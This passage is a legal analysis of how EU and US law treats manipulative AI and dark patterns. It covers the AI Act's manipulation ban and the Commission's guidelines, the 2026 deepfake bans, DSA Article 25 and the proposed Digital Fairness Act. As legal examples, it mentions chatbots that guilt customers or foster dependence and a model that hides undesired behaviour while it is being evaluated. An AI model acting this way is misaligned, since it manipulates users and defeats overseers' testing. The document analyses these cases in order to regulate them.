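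The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) covers subliminal techniques "with the objective to or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour". The words "or the effect of" meant that an enforcer no longer had to prove a company's intent. The covering note's list of main changes to Article 5 includes only one change to the bans on manipulation and exploitation, which is that the exploitation ban would now protect people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The note gives no reason for the move from intent to effect, although that change probably mattered more to companies.

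The Council also changed recital 16 to say that harm could accumulate over time, which answered one of the scholars' objections. In the same recital, it stretched the word "subliminal" to include techniques that people are "even if aware not able to control or resist", such as some used in virtual reality. But an influence that someone notices and understands is not subliminal even in the broad sense, and the article still required the technique to be beyond the person's consciousness. A recital cannot create a prohibition of its own, so a company could have argued that the article excluded the techniques the Council wanted to add.

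Financial harm stayed outside the ban because, according to the recital, EU consumer law already prohibits unfair commercial practices that cause consumers economic harm, whether or not a trader uses AI. Under the same recital, common and legitimate commercial practices should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation, and the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment.

The Council's version would still not have covered the hurt message. The company could no longer have relied on its lack of intent, but the customer had suffered no physical or psychological harm.

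### The Parliament adds techniques and raises the threshold

The Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023. Amendment 215 in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) extends the ban beyond subliminal techniques to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". This solved the problem with the Council's recital, because the article itself now covered techniques that a person might notice. The Parliament also adopted an effect standard, with the same wording as the Council's.

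It also defined material distortion as "appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision" and so causing a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. The Parliament took both parts of this definition almost word for word from the 2005 Directive, replacing "consumer" with "person", so a voter or a patient could rely on a test that courts had developed for shoppers. The definition makes the ban a little narrower than "materially distort" alone would, because an enforcer has to show that the person's ability to decide was impaired. But it also makes clearer to companies what they may do, which the leaked draft had failed to do.

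The Parliament covered more kinds of harm but required the harm to be more serious. It deleted "physical or psychological", so the ban would cover a chatbot that manipulates a pensioner into handing over her savings. The Commission's and the Council's versions would cover that loss only if it also damaged her health. The Parliament then inserted "significant", which would hardly describe an evening of mild anxiety caused by a chatbot. That anxiety might have been enough under the earlier versions, which set no minimum. The Parliament also added harm to groups of people, and repeated in its recital that harm may accumulate.

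The adopted document contains no separate justification for these choices, and the Parliament's rewrite of recital 16 was incomplete. The new recital still refers to "physical or psychological harms" in one sentence and to "significant harm" in others. It describes subliminal components and the exploitation of vulnerabilities at length but contains little about the newly added manipulative and deceptive techniques. It explains that a provider need not intend the harm. It also covers AI systems that use brain-computer interfaces, which can read or influence neural activity, to distort behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

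The final text of the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities omits two of the Parliament's proposals. One would have allowed subliminal techniques in approved therapy if the patient or a guardian had given specific informed consent. The other would have extended Article 5(1)(b) to protect people whose "known or predicted personality traits" made them easier to exploit. This would have restored part of the leaked draft, which had also covered predictions about individuals, and it would have been well suited to covering AI systems that adapt their messages to each user.

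### What the final text settled

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Parliament and the Council adopted the law in the first half of 2024. The negotiators kept the Parliament's list of techniques, its definition of distortion and its "significant harm", and took "reasonably likely" from the Council. The final Article 5(1)(b) covers age, disability and "a specific social or economic situation", but leaves out personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum credits the Parliament's amendments with adding the social and economic category, but the Council had included it about six months before the Parliament did.

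Recital 29 combines the explanations from earlier drafts. The Council had written that people may be aware of a subliminal influence and still be unable to resist it, and the recital extends this to manipulative and deceptive techniques. It describes significant harm as an important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and it keeps the point that harm can accumulate over time. The therapy exception became a statement that the ban does not affect lawful medical treatment, and the recital similarly protects ordinary advertising that complies with the law.

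The negotiators therefore answered several of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objections, at least in part. A company can no longer avoid the ban just by denying that it intended to distort behaviour, and harm to groups counts. A company can still blame outside factors for the distortion, but Recital 29 limits this excuse to factors it could not reasonably foresee and mitigate. A dating app whose recommendations predictably turn discriminatory would find it harder to blame its users. But the article does not settle how to divide responsibility between a company that classifies people and another that exploits the classification. The legislators also kept a harm requirement, which was the scholars' main objection, and in one respect made it stricter.

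That requirement still protects the company whose chatbot acts hurt. Guilt could count as a manipulative technique, and an enforcer might show that it impaired some customers' ability to decide, but losing one monthly fee is unlikely to count as significant harm. In the final law, legislators restored most of what the Commission had removed from the leaked draft, but they did not lower the threshold back to "detriment".

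### How the Commission interprets the ban

The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines on them two days later. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. They are still the most detailed official account of what the prohibitions' terms mean.

In the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban has four cumulative conditions:

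1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion and from the distortion to the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum treats as a fifth condition. An enforcer can act before harm occurs if there is evidence that a system is capable of distorting behaviour and reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This evidence may include scientific knowledge and information about how the system affects people in real life.

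One of the European Commission's examples shows how these conditions apply without intent. A company offers a chatbot meant to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and one has a heart attack. The company didn't intend this, but it could reasonably have expected certain users to follow the advice and took no suitable precautions. The Commission considers the system prohibited. It would conclude otherwise if a user's behaviour changed because of events in their personal life that the company could not have foreseen.

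The Commission interprets "purposefully" by looking at what a technique is designed to do or "objectively" aims at, so the word does not bring back a requirement of intent. It accepts that a system may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because manipulation gets better ratings from the people whose feedback is used to train it. A company may therefore break the law even if no employee wrote the manipulative message. But the guidelines make an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce likely significant harm. The article itself contains no such defence. The exception gives companies a reason to take precautions, but it also moves attention from the effect on users to the company's conduct.

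The Commission uses "subliminal techniques" in both the narrow and the broad sense. Its examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice, but also "temporal manipulation", in which a system alters a user's sense of time to cause impatience or dependence. With temporal manipulation, the user may see everything on the screen without noticing its effect. None of the examples is unlawful by itself, because the ban's other conditions must also be met.

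The guidelines bring back two subjects from the leaked draft. They include the formation of opinions and beliefs in their account of impaired decision-making, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective and difficult to apply. They also treat dark patterns as a manipulative or deceptive technique when significant harm is likely, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The leaked draft had required only detriment in both cases.

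#### Lawful persuasion and hallucinations

Material distortion must involve coercion, manipulation or deception that goes beyond lawful persuasion; minor influence is not enough. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that a system may appeal to emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. For example, a music service may detect a listener's mood and recommend songs to match it, while avoiding too much depressing material. Complying with other laws, such as those on data protection, also helps a company show that it respects users' autonomy. This is convenient for companies, but it makes the boundary of lawful persuasion depend partly on how well those other laws deal with manipulation.

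The chatbot's message saying it is hurt would be harder to classify as persuasion if that claim is false. The company would have a stronger argument that its customers suffered no significant harm.

False information alone does not make a system deceptive. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false statements that their developers did not intend. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that a system that does this incidentally "may not be considered" to deploy deceptive techniques, given the current limits of the technology. It expects the provider to warn users, build in safeguards and keep the system out of sensitive contexts such as health, education and elections, where errors could do serious damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary states that hallucinations fall outside the ban if the provider has communicated the possibility, but the Commission does not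 promise that a warning will be enough.

One of the Commission's examples is a model that has learned to deceive. It recognises when people are evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes afterwards. Such a system could be prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission thus distinguishes a pattern that helps a system achieve an objective from a random mistake such as a hallucination, even where no human intended either.

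#### How much harm is significant?

The guidelines list factors for judging harm, including its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, whether it accumulates and how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises or temporary discomfort would normally not count as significant harm, although a child's injury might count for more than an adult's. Scale alone is not enough, because the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case", so even a million unwanted monthly fees might not qualify.

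Companion apps come closer to falling under the ban. The Commission describes an app that imitates human emotions, makes users dependent on it and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments would help prove that such a technique works, but an enforcer would also need evidence that staying longer in a chat seriously harmed someone.

Loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone may experience it, but the Commission notes that exploiting it may still violate Article 5(1)(a). In such cases, an authority would normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. If the system tailors its messages too closely for this standard to be useful, the authority may consider a specific individual instead. This approach is more flexible than the Directive's reliance on the average consumer,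 and it partly makes up for the loss of the Parliament's clause on personality traits.

### Enforcement

Companies that violate Article 5 risk the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because of these fines, and because violations of the bans interfere most with other people's freedoms, the European Commission asks authorities in its guidelines to interpret the bans narrowly in doubtful cases. Legislators, by contrast, had widened the text over three years of drafting.

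Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this enforcement system highly fragmented and decentralised. It is uncertain whether any authority had taken action under Article 5(1)(a) by December 2026. The Commission's examples are mostly hypothetical, so they don't show what evidence of distortion or significant harm would satisfy a court.

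### Two new bans in 2026

Legislators can act much faster on Article 5 when they agree on a specific target. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the Act and postpone some of its obligations. The proposal contained no new prohibitions, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026 on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The Council's version also covered child sexual abuse material.

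The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) attributes the ban directly to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to make sexualised images of real women and children. A coalition of 57 members of the Parliament had pushed for the ban. Parliament and Council reached a deal in May. Lawmakers approved the package on 16 June (MLex, *EU lawmakers approve nudifier app ban in AI omnibus package*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July. Companies had until 2 December to make their systems comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

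The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither clause requires proof that anyone's decision changed or that a particular victim suffered significant harm. An investigator can examine the image and ask whether the person consented, but a manipulation case requires some account of what a user would have decided without the manipulation.

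The drafters still had to decide when to hold the maker of a general-purpose image generator responsible. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to produce such material, or if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and the system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce the material without significant technical modification. A company or other organisation that uses the system is liable only if its purpose is to create the material. Another paragraph makes clear that editing an existing image does not count as manipulating it if the edit neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Cuatrecasas notes that the final text describes what triggers the ban in more detail than either institution's first version.

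These bans had other advantages over the ban on manipulation besides a clearer target. A scandal had created strong political support for them. Both institutions also had a deadline for finishing the negotiations, because the same package postponed obligations for high-risk systems that would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August 2026. The legislators described the forbidden output in fairly concrete terms but used open-ended language for a company's safeguards, where "reasonable" and "adequate" will also need interpretation.

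## What did the EU's dark-pattern ban leave out, and why?

The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers a dark pattern only if an AI system is involved and significant harm is likely. Two years earlier, the EU had banned dark patterns without either condition in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on how social networks, marketplaces and other online intermediaries treat users and their content. Article 25 describes the forbidden conduct broadly, but it binds only online platforms. It also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and these include most of what people usually call dark patterns. In November 2026 the Commission proposed to fill much of that gap with the Digital Fairness Act.

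### How Article 25 entered the law

The Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, dated 15 December 2020, had no article on manipulative design. The Council added a rule in the position ministers agreed on 25 November 2021, but only for online marketplaces, where consumers buy from independent traders.

The version that the Parliament adopted on 20 January 2022 was much wider. Under its Article 13a, no provider of intermediary services could use its interface to distort or impair a user's ability to make a free, autonomous and informed choice. Intermediary services include internet access and web hosting as well as platforms. The Parliament also listed five forbidden practices:

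- giving one option more visual prominence when asking for consent
- asking repeatedly for consent to data processing that the user has refused
- urging users to change a setting they have already chosen
- making it significantly harder to end a service than to sign up for it
- asking for consent when the user has already objected automatically, for example through a browser setting

The Commission could have updated this list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

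Negotiators reached a deal on 23 April 2022, with a scope between the two positions. The final article, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, applies to "providers of online platforms". They may not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions.

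The list of practices lost its binding force. Article 25(3) only allows the Commission to issue guidelines on some of them, such as giving certain choices more prominence. Recital 67 gives more examples and describes dark patterns as distorting choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a platform cannot defend itself by denying intent. *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that this recital names dark patterns, but that no official definition extends beyond online platforms.

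The negotiators also changed how the ban relates to other laws. The Parliament's version was "without prejudice" to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, so an authority could have applied both laws to the same screen. Under the final Article 25(2), the prohibition "shall not apply to practices covered by" the GDPR or the 2005 Directive on unfair commercial practices.

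### What the two limits exclude

The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information supplied by its users and makes it available to the public, such as Instagram, a marketplace or an app store. An airline's booking page is not a platform because the airline publishes its own offers, and a newspaper's site does not become one merely because readers can comment on articles. The Act also exempts most platforms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover.

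Article 25 would therefore not apply to the chatbot that acts hurt when a customer tries to cancel, if the company is selling subscriptions to its own service. A large dating app using the same chatbot would count as a platform, but trying to keep a paying customer is a commercial practice towards a consumer, so under the carve-out the 2005 Directive would apply instead.

The stated reason for the carve-out is to avoid overlap. According to recital 67, the rules on dark patterns should cover only practices that the two older laws do not. A good argument for this is that a company redesigning a button needs to know which test the button has to pass and which authority will judge it. If two authorities apply different tests, one may order a change that the other considers unnecessary, or both may fine the company for the same screen.

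But the older laws are broad. The 2005 Directive applies to almost everything a business does to promote, sell or supply a product to consumers, and the GDPR to almost any use of personal data. Most dark patterns are meant to get a consumer's money or data, so critics could reasonably say that the older laws left little for Article 25 to prohibit. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the result as a gap that the Digital Services Act "deliberately left open".

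The phrase "covered by" makes the gap harder to measure because it could refer to practices that the Directive prohibits or to all practices within its scope, including those it permits. Suppose a marketplace pressures shoppers with a design that a court thinks would not sway the average consumer. The Directive then permits the design. If "covered" refers to the Directive's whole scope, Article 25 does not apply to the design, even though no other law prohibits it.

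### A cookie banner under three laws

Many websites ask visitors to accept cookies, small files that can track what people do online. A misleading banner might offer a large green button to accept them all and a pale link to "options", where visitors must reject forty advertising companies one by one.

Article 25 does not cover this banner on a newspaper's website, because the newspaper is not a platform. It does not cover the banner on a social network either, because the banner asks for consent to process personal data and the GDPR sets the conditions for that consent. Consent must be informed and freely given, and users must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires websites to get consent before placing most cookies on a person's device. Article 25(2) does not mention that directive, so a lawyer might argue that Article 25 still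 covers placing the cookies. The argument would probably fail, because the ePrivacy rules use the GDPR's standard of consent.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, used these rules to fine Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million on 31 December 2021 because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The carve-out therefore did not make such banners lawful.

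The 2005 Directive may also apply if a shop falsely tells visitors that the checkout will not work without advertising cookies, because this may mislead them into a decision about using the shop. Article 25 becomes relevant if a social network uses the same kind of pale link, several menus deep, to hide the form for reporting a violent threat. A user who reports a threat is not buying anything or agreeing to the use of personal data, so neither of the older laws clearly covers the design.

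The carve-out was meant to prevent duplication, but it also kept the best-resourced enforcer, the Commission, from acting against the most common dark patterns. The Commission can enforce the Digital Services Act directly against the largest platforms and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. National authorities enforce the 2005 Directive and the GDPR, usually with less money and fewer staff for each case.

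### Enforcement of Article 25

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision finding a violation of the Digital Services Act. One of the three violations was of Article 25 and concerned the blue checkmark. Twitter had given the checkmark to accounts whose identity it had checked. X gave it to anyone who paid for a subscription and still called those accounts "verified", although it did not meaningfully check who was behind them. The other two violations concerned X's advertisement archive and researchers' access to its public data, so only part of the fine was for the checkmark.

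The Commission had opened the case on 18 December 2023 and published preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. It argued that the checkmark exposed users to scams and impersonation and made it harder for them to judge whether accounts and posts were authentic. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to verify their users, but the Commission held that a platform may not falsely claim to have verified them.

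This case suited Article 25 because the affected decision was mostly whether to trust an account, which need not involve a purchase or consent to data processing. The Commission could also compare the word "verified" with what X actually did, as in an ordinary deception case. It therefore avoided the hardest question about manipulation, which is how a truthful or merely emotional message might bypass someone's judgement.

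Other cases come closer to manipulation in that sense. On 24 October 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their systems for reporting illegal content. It said that unnecessary steps could confuse users and discourage them from finishing a report. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a decision.

Courts can apply Article 25 too. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in an urgent case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Users could choose a feed not based on profiling, but the apps kept switching back to the profiled one. The judge considered this a prohibited dark pattern and ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. Profiling uses personal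 data, so a judge who read the carve-out more broadly might have told Bits of Freedom to rely on the GDPR.

### The same words for every trader

While the Commission was building these cases, dark patterns remained common in ordinary shops and apps. Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, cites the Commission's finding that more than 80% of popular shopping websites and mobile apps used manipulative marketing tactics, which cost consumers an estimated €10.3 billion a year. The 2005 Directive already prohibited many of those tactics. A legal ban may therefore do little to stop a practice, which weakens the argument that a second ban is redundant.

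Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, blames the effort of proving unfairness case by case. She advises European Digital Rights, a network that campaigned for stricter rules, but officials and consumer groups had also called for new legislation. The Council of the European Union, in its *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (February 2026), recognised gaps in enforcement and legal certainty. BEUC (2026), the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, asked for a general ban on dark patterns and a list of named ones.

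The Commission's proposal of 11 November 2026 includes both. Article 10(1) repeats much of Article 25's wording but applies to any trader with an online interface.

| | Article 25, Digital Services Act | Article 10, proposed Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Online platforms, except most small ones | Every trader with an online interface |
| Protected persons | All users, including businesses | Consumers |
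| Deception and manipulation | The interface "deceives or manipulates" | It is "likely to deceive or manipulate" |
| Other distortion | Of the ability to make free and informed decisions | Of economic behaviour |
| Harm | No requirement | No requirement |
| Blacklist | None | Yes, and the Commission can extend it |

Adding "likely" makes the ban easier to enforce, because an authority would not have to prove that the interface had already misled someone. Replacing "users" with "consumers" narrows the protection. If a marketplace tricks a small business into buying advertising, the business would still have to rely on Article 25.

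"Economic behaviour" may also be narrower than the "free and informed decisions" of Article 25. It still covers more than purchases, because the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A design that keeps someone scrolling could therefore distort economic behaviour, but one that discourages someone from reporting a threat probably would not.

The proposed article would apply to the company whose chatbot acts hurt, and an enforcer would not have to show that losing one monthly fee was significant harm. But Article 10(1) does not specify when a guilt appeal amounts to manipulation. It prohibits interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate, or to "otherwise materially distort" economic behaviour. "Otherwise" suggests that manipulation is itself a kind of material distortion, so the company could argue that its message is not legally manipulative unless it is likely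 to change what customers do.

#### The link to the general clause

The European Commission would keep the Directive's general clause, and Article 5(4)(c) links it to the new rules, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. A trader who violates any obligation in the digital fairness chapter automatically commits an unfair commercial practice, so an authority that proves a violation of Article 10 would not also have to show that the trader fell short of professional diligence.

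Some researchers wanted to change the general clause itself. A DSA Observatory policy brief (May 2026) proposed adding a concept of "digital professional diligence". A trader would breach its duty of care by exploiting a digital asymmetry, the advantage it gains from controlling the interface and knowing a great deal about the user. The brief also proposed widening "commercial practices" to include every influence and design that a consumer encounters online. This approach is more flexible than a new ban on certain interfaces, but judges would have had to decide which asymmetries are unfair, since nearly every company knows more about its website's design than visitors do. The Commission kept the old clause and added specific duties.

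### The blacklist

Annex I of the proposal keeps the Directive's blacklist and adds a part on deceptive design. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported ten entries two days before publication, and the published list also has ten. The Commission therefore did not shorten the list at the last moment. In 2021, by contrast, it drastically rewrote the AI Act's ban between the leak and the official proposal.

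Domínguez de Olazábal mentions three of the entries: fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways of refusing. The European Commission also targets false claims that stock is low, extras already ticked in the basket, and nagging pop-ups. For these practices, an authority would need to show only what appeared on the screen.

Several of the entries make existing rules more specific. Since 2005 the Directive's blacklist has forbidden traders from falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush consumers into a decision, which already covers many fake countdown clocks. Consumers can already reclaim money paid for extras that the trader ticked in advance. The new list matters more for practices such as nagging, where each request may be truthful and the pressure comes from repetition. A chatbot that pleads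 with a departing customer five times could fall under the entry on reversing decisions, but a single plea would still have to be assessed under Article 10(1).

Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add or modify entries by delegated act, much as the Parliament proposed for its own list in 2022. This would help regulators keep up with companies that redesign a banned screen just enough to fall outside the entry describing it. Article 29 addresses the same problem by prohibiting any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness.

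The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over the Commission's delegated power. Under the EU treaties, the Commission may use such a power to change only the non-essential parts of a law, and a ban that applies in all circumstances might count as essential. Sibony and colleagues instead want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, because the present wording covers only its digital part. The Commission could ban a new guilt appeal on a screen by itself, but the legislature would have to amend the list to ban the same appeal by door-to-door sellers.

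### What the Commission left out

The clearest omission concerns advertising. When the Commission opened its public consultation in July 2025, it was considering measures against personalised advertisements that exploit personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban of this kind, but Article 12 of the published text prohibits personalised advertising based on profiling only when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when the advertising uses especially sensitive data such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation.

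A lender that targets expensive loans at people who seem to be in debt would probably fall outside Article 12, because financial difficulty is not one of the sensitive categories. An authority could still use the general rules on aggressive practices, under which exploiting a serious misfortune can be unlawful. But it would have to prove undue influence in each case, the kind of work the new chapter was meant to reduce.

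It is unlikely that the Commission dropped the wider ban because "vulnerable" was impossible to define. Article 5 of the proposal sets a test of vulnerability, and Article 13 uses it in the neighbouring rule on personalised prices. Under that rule, a trader may not use profiling to set a price in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm if it knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The Commission could have applied the same conditions to advertising. The ban would have been fairly narrow, since neither article obliges a trader to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable, but it would have covered a lender that deliberately selected people in debt.

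Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money problems can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these states from behaviour. But an advertiser may use a system that finds the most responsive audience without labelling anyone as lonely or poor. A ban that depends on what the trader knows would miss that advertiser, while a ban based on the effect on consumers could apply to much ordinary advertising.

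#### Off by choice or off by default

The Commission also chose a weaker remedy for addictive design. Article 17 would require companies to let consumers switch off features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain interactions with AI that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. BEUC had asked for these features to be off by default, and the Commission considered requiring this for all users but rejected it.

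According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the impact assessment gives disruption to business models and consumers' experience as part of the reason. This is unrelated to definition, because the law has to identify addictive features whether they start on or off. Among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred features that consumers opt into, although the respondents are not a representative sample.

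The rule on free trials has a gap that is easier to close. A trial could become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed this at the end. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments, note that the rule covers only free trials. A company could avoid it by charging one euro. The Parliament or the Council could close the gap by adding a few words about trials at a symbolic price.

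### Two laws that defer to each other

Concern about overlap also influenced the new proposal. Busch and colleagues report that other laws, including the Digital Services Act, would take precedence over the Digital Fairness Act where their rules overlap. The publication suggests that the Commission wanted to avoid complaints about overregulation. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück University, has the initial impression that the new rules fit well into the existing framework and fill gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

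How the two laws would fit together is less certain for dark patterns. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act excludes practices covered by the 2005 Directive, and the European Commission proposes replacing references to the Directive in other laws with references to the Digital Fairness Act. If a marketplace nags consumers to buy insurance, Article 25 would give way to the Digital Fairness Act, which would give way to the Digital Services Act wherever the two overlap. A court would probably avoid this circle by finding that Article 25 does not cover the practice, so the laws do not overlap and the Digital Fairness Act applies. But the marketplace would have another argument it could use to delay the case. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks for clarification of how the laws relate.

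If courts read the texts this way, the new law would narrow the old ban. Article 10 would instead cover many platform designs that affect consumers as customers, including those that keep people using a service. Article 25 would remain useful for business users and for decisions with little economic content, such as whether to report a post.

The carve-out from Article 25 would matter less if the Commission could pursue the excluded cases under consumer law. A companion proposal would give it power to investigate large cases that affect consumers across the EU and to impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). The Commission also wants to replace the Directive with a regulation because it can enforce only rules that apply directly. The carve-out would then no longer decide whether the Commission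 or a national authority handles a major case.

The current terms would give traders twelve months to comply after the regulation enters into force, but the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on them. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which all of the regulation's rules are expected to apply by 2030 at the latest.

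## What happened to manipulation clauses in American bills?

Two American senators proposed a ban on dark patterns more than three years before the EU adopted Article 25, but Congress has never passed it. State legislators used similar wording in privacy laws, mostly to define when a person's consent to data collection is valid. Several states later drafted broad bills on manipulation by AI systems. In Texas and California, legislators narrowed these drafts to specific harms or replaced them with a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine.

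### The DETOUR Act in Congress

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in April 2019. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *DETOUR Act to Ban Dark Patterns on Internet*, the bill covered only online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period. It barred these companies from designing an interface for obtaining consent or user data whose aim or "substantial effect" was to obscure, subvert or impair "user autonomy, decision-making, or choice".

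The senators joined an intent standard and an effect standard with "or", so an enforcer could have used whichever was easier to prove. The ban had no harm threshold and did not require the user to be unaware of the influence. Its main limit was its link to consent and data. It would probably not have covered the chatbot that acts hurt, even at a very large company, because that behaviour is meant to keep a customer's money. According to BillTrack50 (2019), other clauses prohibited psychological experiments on users without informed consent and designs that lead children to compulsive use.

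*DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC*, from the think tank American Action Forum, objected that a loose definition could cover many internet services and that the bill "massively extends" the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The bill's central phrase was open to argument because "autonomy" has no settled legal meaning and a company could not easily tell when an effect on it became "substantial".

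The sponsors still kept the phrase almost unchanged when they reintroduced the bill in December 2021 and July 2023. Their press release described the target as interfaces that "intentionally impair user autonomy" (U.S. Senate, 2023), although the bill would also have covered companies that did so by accident. The main changes were in other provisions, such as one in the 2023 bill that would have required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop resources on interface design (BillTrack50, 2023).

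The Senate's commerce committee never voted on any of DETOUR's three versions. Nobody had to negotiate over the wording, so the bill's failure reveals little about whether its definition was workable. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, was a better test. A comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (2023) shows that this bill used DETOUR's phrase to decide when consent was invalid, but applied it to "a reasonable individual's autonomy". That would have given courts a standard similar to Europe's average consumer. The full House never voted on the bill, largely because members disagreed about whether it should override stronger state privacy laws, a dispute that had little to do with its clause on dark patterns.

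### California's definition of a dark pattern

California's voters put similar words into law in November 2020, when they approved the California Privacy Rights Act. The Act defines a dark pattern as an interface designed or manipulated with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Unlike DETOUR, it does not mention purpose. An enforcer therefore need not prove intent, but must show a substantial effect even when the intent is clear.

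The Act's most important rule on dark patterns is that an agreement obtained through one is not consent. A shop that tricks a visitor into accepting the sale of her personal data therefore has no valid permission to sell it. But the Act does not ban dark patterns in general, so if the shop uses the same trick to sell her a more expensive pair of shoes, she has to rely on other consumer law.

The definition left details to regulations. California's attorney general had already issued rules in March 2021 under an earlier privacy law. They prohibited double negatives such as "Don't Not Sell My Personal Information" and barred businesses from requiring more steps to opt out of data sales than to opt back in. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which the 2020 Act created, proposed a fuller set of rules in July 2022 and completed it in March 2023.

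The agency made two changes between those dates. Its draft told businesses to avoid "manipulative language" and wording that "guilts or shames" people into a choice, such as a refusal button reading "No, I like paying full price". The final rule instead prohibits choice architecture that impairs or interferes with a person's ability to choose. Wording that induces guilt may still do that, but an enforcer has to prove it. The draft also said that a design could be a dark pattern "regardless of a business's intent". In the final version, intent is a factor but not a decisive one, and a business can still be responsible if it knows about a harmful effect and doesn't fix it.

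The final rules kept a more measurable requirement that the path to the more private option may not be longer or harder than the path to the less private one. The agency relied on this in March 2025, when Honda agreed to pay $632,500 over several violations. One concerned a cookie tool that let visitors accept all cookies with one click but required two steps to refuse advertising cookies. The agency could show this violation by counting clicks, without deciding what autonomy means. Colorado, Connecticut and Texas have adopted similar definitions in their privacy laws.

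### How the FTC acts without a definition

Federal law has no general definition of manipulation, but the FTC can often act against it under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the agency's policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC does not have to prove intent under either test.

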